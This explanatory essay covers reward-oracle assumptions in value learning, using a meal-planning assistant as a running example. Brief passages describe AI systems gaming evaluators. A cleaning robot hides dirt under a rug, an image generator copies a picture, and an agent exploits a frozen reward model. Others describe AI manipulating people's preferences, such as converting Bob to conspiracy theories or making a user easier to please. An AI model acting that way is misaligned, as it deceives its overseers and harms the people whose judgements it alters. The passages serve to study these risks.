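# Oracle access to reward functions as a modelling assumption in value learning

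## What does it mean to give a learner a reward oracle?

Value learning studies how a machine can learn what to pursue from evidence about human goals, without being given a finished formula. Much of its theory borrows the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The rewards come from a reward function, a rule that scores each situation or action by how good it is for the intended goal. The designer can write that rule down for a board game, but in value learning the learner does not have it. Many papers therefore assume an oracle, an idealised source that returns the true reward of any case the learner submits, without showing how it computed the answer.

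Writers on AI safety also use "oracle" for an AI system that only answers people's questions. Here, the machine asks the questions, and the oracle is whoever or whatever does the judging, such as a person or a program that checks proofs. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) use the word this way in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The agent sends queries to an oracle, in practice usually a human labeller, and each answer gives a hint about the reward.

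Suppose the user of a meal-planning assistant can rate any menu it proposes from 1 to 10, but cannot write a formula for a good menu because the formula would have to balance cost, spice and what the children refused yesterday. Regan (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describes the general problem that people often find it complex and slow to specify rewards precisely. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, respond by splitting the task into learning what to achieve, which is where the oracle belongs, and learning how to achieve it.

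### The vocabulary, in dinners

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential decisions. Kaufmann and colleagues write it as (S, A, P, R, d₀, γ). For the assistant, a state in S is the food in the kitchen this evening and what the household has eaten lately. An action in A is a menu. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that serving menu a in state s leads to state s′ tomorrow, such as one where the spinach is gone and the chicken is a day older. R(s, a) is the reward of that menu on that evening, d₀ is the distribution of starting states, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that discounts later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

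A policy, π, is a rule for choosing which menu to serve in each state. The return of a run of dinners is the discounted sum of their rewards, so three dinners worth 6, 8 and 5 have a return of 6 + 7.2 + 4.05 = 17.25 when γ is 0.9. Regret is the shortfall against the best policy chosen with full knowledge. Without discounting, if that policy averages 8 points a dinner and the assistant averages 6.5 over its first thirty dinners, the assistant's regret is 45 points. Much of the theory simplifies further by assuming that each evening's choice has no effect on the next, which researchers call a bandit problem.

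### Formula, oracle or notebook

With the full formula, the assistant can score a million menus overnight without asking anyone. It can also use the formula's structure. If one term subtracts two points for every repeated ingredient, for example, the assistant can rule out whole families of menus without scoring them. It already knows the goal and only has to learn how to reach it.

With an oracle, it can find the score of any menu it picks, one at a time, and it sees the scores alone. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define such access for language models. For each prompt x the learner selects up to N responses y and submits them to a "reward oracle", which returns numbers whose average is r\*(x, y), the underlying reward. The learner may choose each response in the light of earlier answers. (Their paper also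 has a "sampling oracle", which draws text from the language model and carries no information about reward.)

The third possibility is a fixed set of past ratings. The user filled a notebook with ratings last year and can no longer answer questions. Foster and colleagues treat this as the special case in which every response comes from the starting policy rather than being chosen by the learner.

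With 200 dishes and seven dinners, there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ possible weeks, so a notebook of a thousand rated weeks covers fewer than one in ten trillion of them. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about text, noting that many different reward functions fit the recorded ratings perfectly and almost all of them are wrong about unrated text.

A learner benefits from choosing its questions even in tiny problems. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot with four moves collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. Only two routes could plausibly be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot need only ask about the apple and the corn, two questions instead of four. Existing ratings for the cherry and the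 pear would not help it choose between the routes.

Nishikawa and Suzuki (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, prove that choosing queries can greatly reduce the number a learner needs. Their reward has layers, as if the choice of side dish on a menu mattered only once the main dish was right, and the choice of sauce only once the side dish was right. Menus drawn at random almost never reach the deeper layers, while a learner that picks its queries can move toward them step by step. Suppose that the weight of the i-th layer shrinks as 1/i² and that the learner pays little or no penalty for straying from its starting policy. The regret then falls roughly as n^(−1/5) in the number n of chosen queries, so halving it takes about 32 times as many queries. If the responses come from the fixed starting distribution instead, the regret can fall as slowly as a logarithm.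 A quantity proportional to 1/log n, for example, halves only when n is squared, as from a thousand ratings to a million. The theorem is about layered rewards, and for a flatter reward a fixed set of ratings may do nearly as well as chosen queries.

### Six claims in one assumption

"The learner has a reward oracle" sounds like a single assumption. In its full form it contains six:

1. A true reward exists.
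2. The learner can query any input, hypothetical ones included.
3. The answers are correct.
4. The learner knows the price of an answer.
5. Neither asking nor acting changes the answers.
6. The answers come in a usable form: numbers, comparisons, or yes and no.

A model can grant some of these and deny others, and each denial turns the menu problem into a different problem.

Giving a learner a reward oracle assumes that a true reward exists. Chaudhari and colleagues call it an "oracular reward", R\*, which assigns one number to each pair of prompt and output. They note that R\* may be impossible to access or learn, but that researchers assume it exists anyway. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions this requires. Preferences over possible histories, and over gambles between them, must be complete (every pair is ranked, possibly as a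 tie), transitive (no cycles), independent and continuous. Independence means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate. Continuity means that if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as the middle one. These four conditions give a utility for whole histories. To break that utility into rewards for single steps, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which governs how delaying a history affects its value.

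The user can fail these conditions without being foolish. If she prefers curry to stew, stew to soup and soup to curry, no scores for the three dishes can match her preferences. If she has no view on whether her grandmother's lamb recipe beats a dinner that harms no animals, completeness fails, and making her answer "5 out of 10" records a preference she doesn't have. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly limits reward functions to goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. When there is no true reward, more ratings can't help the assistant estimate it.

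A milder failure concerns the oracle's inputs. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some combinations of task and environment, no reward function defined on single steps can express the task. An example is never serving the same dish two evenings in a row when the state omits the previous evening's dinner. In this case, the designer can fix the problem by adding that dinner to the state.

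**The learner can query any input.** If every seafood menu in a user's past was expensive, her low ratings may mean that she dislikes seafood or that she dislikes high prices. Ratings of her usual dinners will never show which, but a question about cheap tinned sardines will. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that constructs such cases and asks the user to label them. The program is steered toward realistic cases because unconstrained ones can be incomprehensible to the user.

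*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) drops the claim and lets the learner see only the reward of the action it is currently taking. The assistant would then have to serve the sardines to learn the reward for serving them. That is tolerable for sardines, but a peanut sauce could harm a guest whose allergy nobody has mentioned.

**The answers are correct.** This assumption has stronger and weaker versions. Chaudhari and colleagues assume that the same text gets the same score every time. Foster and colleagues assume only that the scores are right on average, which mostly means that the learner needs more ratings. If independent ratings scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 2, the mean of sixteen has a standard error of 0.5. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, such as that of a user who adds two points to any menu with a pretty photograph.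 In some experiments the answers are correct by construction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) compares human judges with a "synthetic oracle", a program that always prefers whichever clip of behaviour earned more of the task's real reward.

**The learner knows the query cost.** In Krueger and colleagues' model, each observation of a reward has a constant cost c, known in advance, and the learner maximises total reward minus total cost. An assistant that knows a question causes the user half a point of annoyance can weigh this against the better dinners the answer may lead to. If the annoyance is unknown, and five times as high on evenings when a child is ill, the assistant also has to learn the cost, by asking questions that annoy her. Other models count queries without assigning them a cost. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025), for instance, measures efficiency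 by the total number of queries, so every query counts equally.

**Neither asking nor acting changes the answers.** This assumption is easy to miss because the usual notation, R(s, a), has no term for the learner's past actions. But if an assistant chooses salty food for a user for six weeks, she may come to rate salty menus higher. The assistant can then raise its ratings either by planning better menus or by making her easier to please, and it is no longer clear whether "true reward" refers to her tastes before or after the six weeks. Kaufmann and colleagues report a debate over the danger that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimise.

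**The answers come in a usable form.** Each query q has an answer y. For a numerical rating, q is a menu a, and y is R(a), perhaps with some noise. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses whole-number ratings from 1 to 10. For a comparison, q is a pair (a, b), and y is ≻, ≺ or =, meaning that a is better than, worse than or equal to b. For a yes-or-no question, y is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

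Comparisons need a bridge back to numbers, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers a to b:

P(a ≻ b) = exp(βR(a)) / [exp(βR(a)) + exp(βR(b))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R(a) − R(b)))]

The coefficient β measures how reliably the judge follows the reward. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that she picks the better menu approaches 1. If β = 1 and the curry is worth 7 and the stew 6, she chooses the curry with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. If the stew were worth 4, the probability would be about 0.95. To recover the rewards, a researcher fits a reward model, a learned approximation of R, by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

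As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so a curry scored 7 and a stew scored 6 give the same choice probabilities as a curry scored 2 and a stew scored 1. Comparisons can therefore find the best menu on offer without revealing whether it is any good, which matters if the household could instead order a pizza that nobody has compared with it. Noise in the judge's choices is useful because it reveals the size of the gap between two scores, provided that β is known. If the judge picks the curry 73 times in 100, the learner can calculate the gap, whereas a perfectly consistent judge would reveal only which menu scores higher.

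A yes-or-no answer can reveal the reward completely or reveal very little about it. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023), the reward is always 0 or 1, so one correct answer gives its exact value. If the user's scale runs from 1 to 10 and she says yes to anything above 5, a yes leaves five possible scores. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats praise and punishment as implicit comparisons, where "+1" means that the behaviour was better than the person expected. On that reading, a user who expected a burnt meal will say yes to a plain one.

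Published models combine these claims differently, though all of those below keep the true reward fixed while the learner asks and acts.

| Model | What the learner can ask about | What comes back | How the price enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | The action it is taking now | A number, the reward just earned | A known constant per look |
| Reddy and colleagues | Real or invented behaviour | A label: good, neutral or unsafe | Queries are expensive |
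| Lindner and colleagues | States or stretches of behaviour from a candidate list | A number or a comparison | As few queries as possible |
| Foster and colleagues | Any response to a prompt that arrives by chance | A number, right on average | Total number of queries |
| Nishikawa and Suzuki | Any opening part of a response to a prompt that arrives by chance | The average reward of its random completions, plus noise | A fixed budget of queries |

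## Why do researchers assume that the reward can be queried?

The assumption took shape in AI safety research between 2011 and 2018, and its form comes from much older work in computer science. It fills a gap in an earlier proposal. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents that maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. Dewey's alternative was the "value learner", an agent that starts out without knowing its utility function (its scoring rule for whole histories of the world) and learns it from experience. In symbols, such an agent picks the action a that maximises

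Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

For each history h that might follow action a, the agent works out how probable each candidate utility function U would be given h, then averages the scores these functions assign to h, weighted by those probabilities. All information about human goals is in P(U | h), the rule that turns experience into beliefs about what is good. Dewey's design can handle any utility function if people supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about it.

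Suppose the meal-planning assistant initially assigns a 50% probability to the user loving hot food. She eats a vindaloo and calls it good. If the designer has specified that people who love hot food say this 90% of the time and other people 30% of the time, the probability that she loves hot food rises to 75%. Without some such specification, the assistant can't infer anything from her remark. Assuming a reward oracle is about the simplest way to provide one, because the evidence then consists of direct answers about the reward.

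Paul Christiano reached the same assumption from a practical concern, in a series of posts in 2015 and 2016. In image classification, a researcher can label a set of pictures once and train any number of programs on it. One of the posts, *Efficient feedback*, explains why this stops working when people judge a program by its output. If a question-answering system has billions of possible answers, the judge has to score the ones it gives, and these change when the system is replaced or trained further. A program that acts in the world also creates its own situations. For example, an assistant that buys lentils in bulk needs ratings of lentil dinners. Researchers could reuse a database of answers written by people, but a system trained on it gets no credit for a good answer that differs from the written one.

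Christiano's response was to treat human judgement as a scarce input. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. In the active version, the agent chooses which rewards to see. A crude method is to discard the episodes without visible rewards. If one episode in ten has a visible reward, an agent that needs 10,000 rewards must then play 100,000 episodes. The aim is to learn almost as fast as if every reward were visible, by using the other nine episodes to learn how the world works and which easily observed signs predict the reward. In an Atari game, the score is on the screen, so an agent might need to request only a handful of rewards to discover what the digits mean.

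In 2016 Christiano and five co-authors named the wider problem "scalable oversight". Their example is a robot that cleans offices. The robot should be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can inspect every training run that closely, so it has to learn mostly from signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. They also saw a safety benefit in occasional access to the real evaluation. If the robot sweeps dirt under the rug, the user's first reaction becomes a worse guide to the result of a full inspection. A robot judged by the full inspection therefore has a reason to keep the easily checked signs informative.

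Leike and colleagues built these ideas into a research agenda in 2018. They assume that a program can learn the user's intentions accurately enough from feedback, not that it can query a perfect oracle. They also assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They acknowledge exceptions to this second assumption, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer may be no easier than giving one, though evaluation is easier again if the user also wants an explanation.

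### The price of a judgement

Reinforcement learning needs a great many rewards. Leike and colleagues note that a program can take weeks of real time to learn a single Atari game, which makes human feedback on every interaction impractical. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 5,000 human labels took roughly five hours of work, or 3.6 seconds each, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At that pace, judging every step of a ten-million-step training run would take 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, and cost about $72,000.

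A company could pay for those 10,000 hours once, but much of the work would be useless for the next algorithm, for the reasons in *Efficient feedback*. Also, 3.6 seconds is only enough for a quick look. If properly inspecting a cleaned office takes two hours, the same 10,000 hours yield only 5,000 judgements.

### Who may assume what

In his posts, Christiano divides the work so that nobody has to solve everything at once. One group designs a good evaluation and ignores the resources it takes to run. Another finds ways to learn while using the evaluation only a few times, and a third improves the optimiser, the algorithm that searches for behaviour with a high reward.

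Christiano uses Daniel Dewey's term "reward engineering" for the design of the evaluation. The designer has a learner, A, and an evaluator, H, who is smarter than A and makes good decisions. After A has acted, the designer can consult H any number of times and must then give A's behaviour a score from 0 to 1. The scores must make good decisions A's best strategy. The designer can assume that somebody else will make the procedure efficient.

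Even with unlimited consultation this is hard, because the obvious method, having H score A's work directly, can miss cheating. Suppose A is asked to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with a few changes. A needs to have seen only that one picture, while H might have to compare the result with every picture in existence to catch the copying. H can be smarter than A and still know less about how A produced the drawing. Christiano suggests letting H see how A arrived at its output, or training A to explain it.

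The alternatives to querying the reward also have problems. A could imitate H, but if H stacks blocks quickly and succeeds 99% of the time, a clumsier A that copies the speed may knock the tower over every time. A would do better to stack slowly, which H never demonstrates. The designer could instead infer a reward function from H's behaviour, but if H always builds a perfect tower, that behaviour doesn't show whether H would prefer a tall tower or a stable one when A can't manage both.

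Researchers who work on learning from few judgements assume that evaluations are correct but hard to obtain. They have to turn occasional answers into a reward for every step, because ordinary reinforcement learning uses one. *Efficient feedback* proposes training an evaluator program to predict the human ratings, in parallel with the system it scores. The post also gives a reason to prefer comparisons to absolute scores. The judge's standards should rise as the system improves, so old scores would need constant adjustment.

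In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano advises researchers to assume that they can train systems to be good at specific tasks for which they can give feedback on performance, but not to rely on strong assumptions about how the system represents the world or how else it behaves. In particular, they can't count on the optimiser not to exploit a mistake in the reward. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score according to the model rose while its score in the real game collapsed. The reward model therefore needs new human answers while the optimiser is running, so the division of labour between the two groups is less clean than it looks.

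Still, two groups can work on the first two jobs without waiting for each other, because the total cost of calling the evaluator is the number of calls multiplied by the cost of each. Suppose that training calls the evaluator once for every 10,000 calls to the learner, that each call to the evaluator costs 1,000 times as much as a call to the learner, and that everything else adds 10% to the cost of training. The total overhead is then 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%, which Christiano would be happy with. With one call to the evaluator for every 100 to the learner, it would be 10% + 1% × 1,000 = 1,010%. Halving the number of calls to the evaluator saves as much as halving the cost of each.

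The evaluator also has to remain more capable than the learner. Christiano (2017) sketches a loop for this in slides for a talk. An expert trains a weak agent, the two think for longer and find better decisions together, and they then train the next agent. Christiano describes producing the reward function as the key challenge and lists semi-supervised learning as a separate problem.

### Oracles in computer science

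Theorists of computation had been dividing problems in this way for decades. An oracle machine is an abstract computer that can query a black box and receive each answer in a single operation. The box may even solve problems that no ordinary program can, such as the halting problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop.

If a machine with an oracle for problem B can solve problem A, then any algorithm later found for B can replace the oracle, giving an ordinary algorithm for A. Its running time is the machine's own time plus the time the algorithm for B spends answering the queries. The machine's designer does not need to know how to solve B, or whether anyone can.

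Some impossibility results hold even for machines with an oracle. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem still cannot determine, for every machine with the same oracle, whether that machine will stop. An ordinary computer can't do this either, since the machine with the oracle can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

Learning theory adopted the same device to model teachers. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies a learner that has to identify a hidden set by asking questions. In a membership query, the learner names one item, and the oracle answers yes if the item is in the set and no if it isn't. A reward oracle whose rewards are all 0 or 1 answers membership queries. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole set. If the proposal is wrong, the oracle returns a counterexample, an item that is in one of the two sets but not the other. Counting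 these queries measures how much the learner needs to be told, but ignores the effort of answering.

Angluin also had human experts in mind, and saw where they would fall short of an oracle. A doctor can say whether an X-ray shows a tumour, but to ask about a particular combination of features, a learning program would have to produce a realistic X-ray with that combination, which may be difficult. Angluin suggested that a more general question could be more reasonable in that case.

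### What a perfect oracle can prove

A positive result about an oracle shows that a learner succeeds if it receives correct answers, so using the result requires someone to supply them. Leike and colleagues give an extreme case. They prove that if there is any acceptable way for an agent to behave, some reward function makes that behaviour optimal. The function gives a reward every few steps if and only if the agent's history so far is on a list of acceptable histories. The proof is correct, but it leaves open whether a reward model could represent that list or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

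Researchers can sometimes replace the oracle with a source that is easier to obtain but gives a weaker guarantee. Angluin doubts that a human expert can answer equivalence queries correctly. Few people, for example, could confirm that a complete theory of their tastes in food has no mistakes. The learner can instead test the theory on randomly drawn cases. If the theory is wrong about more than a fraction ε of cases, it passes q independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. For ε = 5% and q = 60, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Sixty of the user's ratings can therefore replace the equivalence query, provided that she rates correctly and that future menus resemble the ones in the test. The resulting theory is probably right about most menus, but it may not be exact.

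Negative results should carry over to worse feedback more reliably than positive ones. Suppose that no learner can solve some task within a thousand queries to a perfect oracle. Then no learner can solve it within a thousand queries to a judge who makes random errors or leaves half the questions unanswered. If some method worked with that judge, a learner with the perfect oracle could add the errors or discard the answers itself and run the same method, which contradicts the assumption. The failure can't be blamed on the quality of the feedback, because the task is impossible even with perfect answers.

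The argument resembles a standard theorem of decision theory, which says that free information cannot lower the expected utility of someone who uses it rationally, because they can always ignore it. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, observe that standard decision frameworks deal with uncertainty about facts and take values as fixed. An oracle model fits these frameworks because it treats the true reward as another unknown fact. Better and worse information can therefore be compared against a fixed standard only as long as querying the reward does not change the answers.

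The simulation argument is also much stronger evidence than the failure of one particular algorithm, because it covers every possible method. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent with the correct reward function may still behave badly because it explores too little. An assistant that wrongly believes the oven burns everything might serve salad for years, even though it knows exactly how much the user would enjoy a roast. More accurate ratings would not help, so the oracle is not the cause. Less accurate ratings might even help, since a run of mistakenly low scores for salad could lead the assistant to try the oven.

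The inference fails when real evaluators supply information that the oracle withholds. Angluin's paper contains an example. Suppose that the user wants one particular menu out of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and the assistant can only ask about one menu at a time. In the worst case, every answer is no until a single candidate remains, which takes 1,048,575 queries. Equivalence queries don't help if each proposal has to be a single menu, because the counterexample can be the menu that the assistant has just proposed. One question is enough, however, if the assistant can ask whether its proposal includes the menu she wants and get a counterexample if it doesn't. The only possible counterexample is the menu she wants, so the question works like asking her what she would like.

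The million-query bound holds for a learner that may ask only certain questions, so it doesn't show that people can't communicate their wishes to a machine. *Efficient feedback* warns against building in such a restriction too early. It recommends that researchers try different kinds of feedback and see which work best, instead of treating a fixed form of query as part of the problem.

The same bound weakens if the learner may propose any set. Angluin describes a majority-vote strategy for a learner with N hypotheses about the hidden set. The learner proposes the set of all items that more than half of the surviving hypotheses include. If the proposal is wrong, the counterexample is an item that at least half of those hypotheses misclassify, so the learner can eliminate them. About log₂ N queries are enough, or about 20 for a million hypotheses, but tracking all the hypotheses may take too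 much computation.

Prior knowledge can have a similar effect. A worst-case theorem lets the hidden reward be anything in a large class, but a system that has already learned a lot about people may need only a little feedback to identify it. Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent able to do broad real-world tasks might already have had to learn concepts such as fairness and cooperation. Telling it what its user intends could then take much less feedback than teaching those concepts from scratch. They also note that a system without human-like assumptions may generalise in surprising ways.

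Finally, an imperfect judge may be cheaper. Suppose that a task requires 200 exact answers at $100 each, for a total of $20,000. A rougher judge charges 10 cents a rating and makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging 400 of its ratings reduces the standard error to 0.1 points and costs $40, so 200 nearly exact answers cost $8,000. This takes 80,000 queries instead of 200, which is consistent with the simulation argument. Even if a proof shows that the task can't be done for $10,000 with the perfect oracle, a learner could still do it within that budget by using the rough judge, provided that answers accurate to about a tenth of a point are good enough.

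## Which ethical questions remain once the reward is given?

Reward complexity is the difficulty of writing a reward function down, computing it or learning it from examples. A perfect oracle spares the learner this difficulty, but it may still leave open a normative question about what the learner ought to pursue. Facts about ratings or behaviour alone don't settle that question.

Suppose the meal-planning assistant can look up how much the user and everyone else at the table would enjoy any menu, in any mood they might ever be in. It still can't plan the week until somebody decides whether the user's craving on Friday outweighs her regret on Saturday, and whether a child who hates fish can veto it for a family that loves it. More ratings won't help, because the assistant already has them all. Assuming an oracle therefore separates disagreements caused by missing ratings from those that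 would remain even if every rating were known.

### A person whose ratings change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an AI system knows how a person would rate everything it might do, both now and after any change of mind. It then asks which ratings should count when the AI can cause that change.

A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) is written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S and A are the states and actions of an ordinary MDP. Θ is a set of "cognitive states", which cover anything in the person that affects their ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.

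With this notation, any version of a person can rate any moment, including moments when they have become somebody else. Take Bob, who uses an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two Bobs rate each step as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
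|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he has already become a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants the AI always to show it to him, even if he has recovered. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is optimal for every reward function that the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because the best policy under either of his reward functions is the worst under the other.

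To get a single best policy, the designer has to choose an objective, which says whose ratings to add up. Three natural choices for a run of H steps are:

- Real-time reward, Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), in which Bob rates each step as he is at that step.
- Initial reward, Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), in which Bob as he was at the start rates everything.
- Final reward, Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), in which Bob as he is at the end rates everything.

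Over five steps, starting from natural Bob, the totals are:

| Objective | AI never shows the material | AI always shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 50 | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 |
| Initial reward | 50 | −500 |
| Final reward | 50 | 500 |

Under real-time reward, the AI loses 100 points once for converting Bob and gains 100 at every later step, so converting him scores higher than not converting him in any run of three steps or more. Under final reward, converting him scores higher even in a run of one step, by 100 points to 10, because the Bob who gives the rating exists only as a result of the conversion.

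Maximising initial reward protects Bob here, but only because the AI met him before the conversion. If it meets him afterwards, its best policy is to keep him a conspiracy theorist, and to convert him again if he ever recovers by chance. Maximising initial reward also does not always remove the incentive to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, who most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that maximises his initial reward turns him into a poet and keeps him one, even though his later reward function gives that life −10 points per step.

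Designers already choose between these objectives, often without saying so. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system trained on clicks comes closest to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Learning a user's reward model once and then optimising it is closer to initial reward. Standard training of language models on human comparisons is closer to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. These matches rest on simplifying assumptions about how the systems are trained.

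### Bob and Diana

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energise her, or leave her alone. Tired Diana gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Energised Diana gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, and she wants the nudges even for times when she is tired.

Diana's rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, so any rule that depends only on these will treat the two cases alike. The AI should nudge Diana and convert Bob under real-time and final reward, and leave both as they are under initial reward.

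Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one of their own that was meant to allow only plainly good influence. Under this objective, the AI may follow a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it also stops the AI from getting Diana off the couch, because she objects to every nudge when she is tired.

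Many people would want to protect Bob and nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that nudging her is right, since it overrides someone who has asked to be left alone. Their argument requires only that the right answers in the two cases differ. If they do, nobody can derive them from the mathematical structure, even with every rating known.

One could object that the model would tell the two cases apart if it included the facts that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is good for Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on what the model omits, but they expect that including everything relevant would be very hard in practice. A designer who adds a variable for whether Bob's new beliefs are true must also decide that truth matters here, and how much, because the ratings don't contain that decision.

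Others have reached similar conclusions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates "legitimate" changes in a person's moral judgements, which an AI should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change, for example whether the person had deliberated over all the information. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as controlling how preferences evolve, and concludes that the target stays underdetermined until somebody says which changes count as improvements.

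A defender of real-time reward could argue that Bob is perhaps better off converted, since conversion brings him 300 points and leaving him alone brings 50. This argument assumes that natural Bob's points and converted Bob's points are on the same scale. Suppose that converted Bob's ratings are 10 and −10 instead of 100 and −100. He still ranks every policy in the same order and, if he is perfectly consistent, makes the same choices. Yet over H steps, always showing him the material now brings −100 + 10(H − 1) = 10H − 110 points, while never showing it brings 10H, so conversion scores lower however long the run.

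Letting the two Bobs set their own scales doesn't help. Carroll and colleagues point out that natural Bob could exaggerate his dislike to outweigh his later self, who could then exaggerate in turn, and so on.

### Why an ordinary MDP doesn't choose the objective

Bob's cognitive state could be treated like yesterday's dinner and added to the state of the world. A single reward function could then cover both versions of Bob, and the problem would become an ordinary MDP.

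When the AI shows natural Bob his first conspiracy theory, he changes from natural to converted, and the designer of the new MDP has to assign one reward to that step. Natural Bob would assign it −100, and converted Bob would assign it 100. The enlarged state allows either reward but doesn't determine which one the designer should use. If the designer always uses the person's cognitive state at the start of the step, the result is the real-time objective, which gives the AI an incentive to convert Bob.

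Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let U(ξ) be any function that scores a complete history ξ, including the person's changes of mind. They build an ordinary MDP whose state contains the history so far and whose reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals U(ξ). A policy is optimal in this MDP exactly when it is optimal for U in the original problem.

The proof works for every U, so it gives no reason to choose one over another. Five steps of conspiracy theories have a total reward of −500 in the MDP it produces when U is the initial reward, and 500 when U is the final reward. Both MDPs are valid, and a standard algorithm could solve either. An oracle could also answer questions about the finished MDP accurately, but whoever built the MDP would already have decided whether to use Bob's initial or final reward.

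### Several people with known utilities

The same gap exists when the conflicting ratings belong to different people. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) assume that each person's utility from each decision is known. A social welfare function combines these utilities into one number for the group. If one decision gives two people utilities of 3 and 0 and another gives them 1 and 1, adding the utilities favours the first decision, while comparing the utility of the worse-off person favours the second.

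They study a family of rules called weighted power means. For utilities u₁, …, u_d and weights w₁, …, w_d that sum to 1, the power mean is

M(u; w, p) = (Σ wᵢuᵢᵖ)^(1/p) if p ≠ 0, and Π uᵢ^(wᵢ) if p = 0.

The parameter p controls how the rule treats inequality. Suppose that a curry is worth 9 to one member of a household and 1 to another, while a stew is worth 4 to both. With equal weights, the rules give:

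| p | What the rule measures | Curry (9, 1) | Stew (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | The best-off person's utility | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | The average (utilitarian welfare) | 5 | 4 |
| 1/2 | A mean between the two neighbouring rows | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | The geometric mean (Nash welfare) | 3 | 4 |
| −1 | The harmonic mean | 1.8 | 4 |
| −∞ | The worst-off person's utility (egalitarian welfare) | 1 | 4 |

The household should eat curry if p is above 1/2 and stew if it is below. Everyone knows how much each person likes each dish. Pardeshi and colleagues cite proofs that a few reasonable requirements, such as treating people symmetrically and not depending on the overall scale of the utilities, leave only this family of rules. Those requirements don't determine p. *Optimal Voting* (2026), which uses the same family to evaluate voting rules, includes p = ∞ mainly as a special case because it largely represents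 unfairness. That is a moral judgement about p that few people would dispute, but the choice between 1 and −∞ is much more contested.

Pardeshi and colleagues propose to learn p from a policy maker's past decisions. Someone who picks the stew reveals a p below 1/2, and choices between other pairs can narrow the range. When the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of people. They tested their method on realistic utilities for 18 people involved in a food-donation service, using welfare judgements they generated from chosen values of p. With less noise and more data, the method came closer to the chosen p, though it was less consistent when it learned from comparisons with a negative p.

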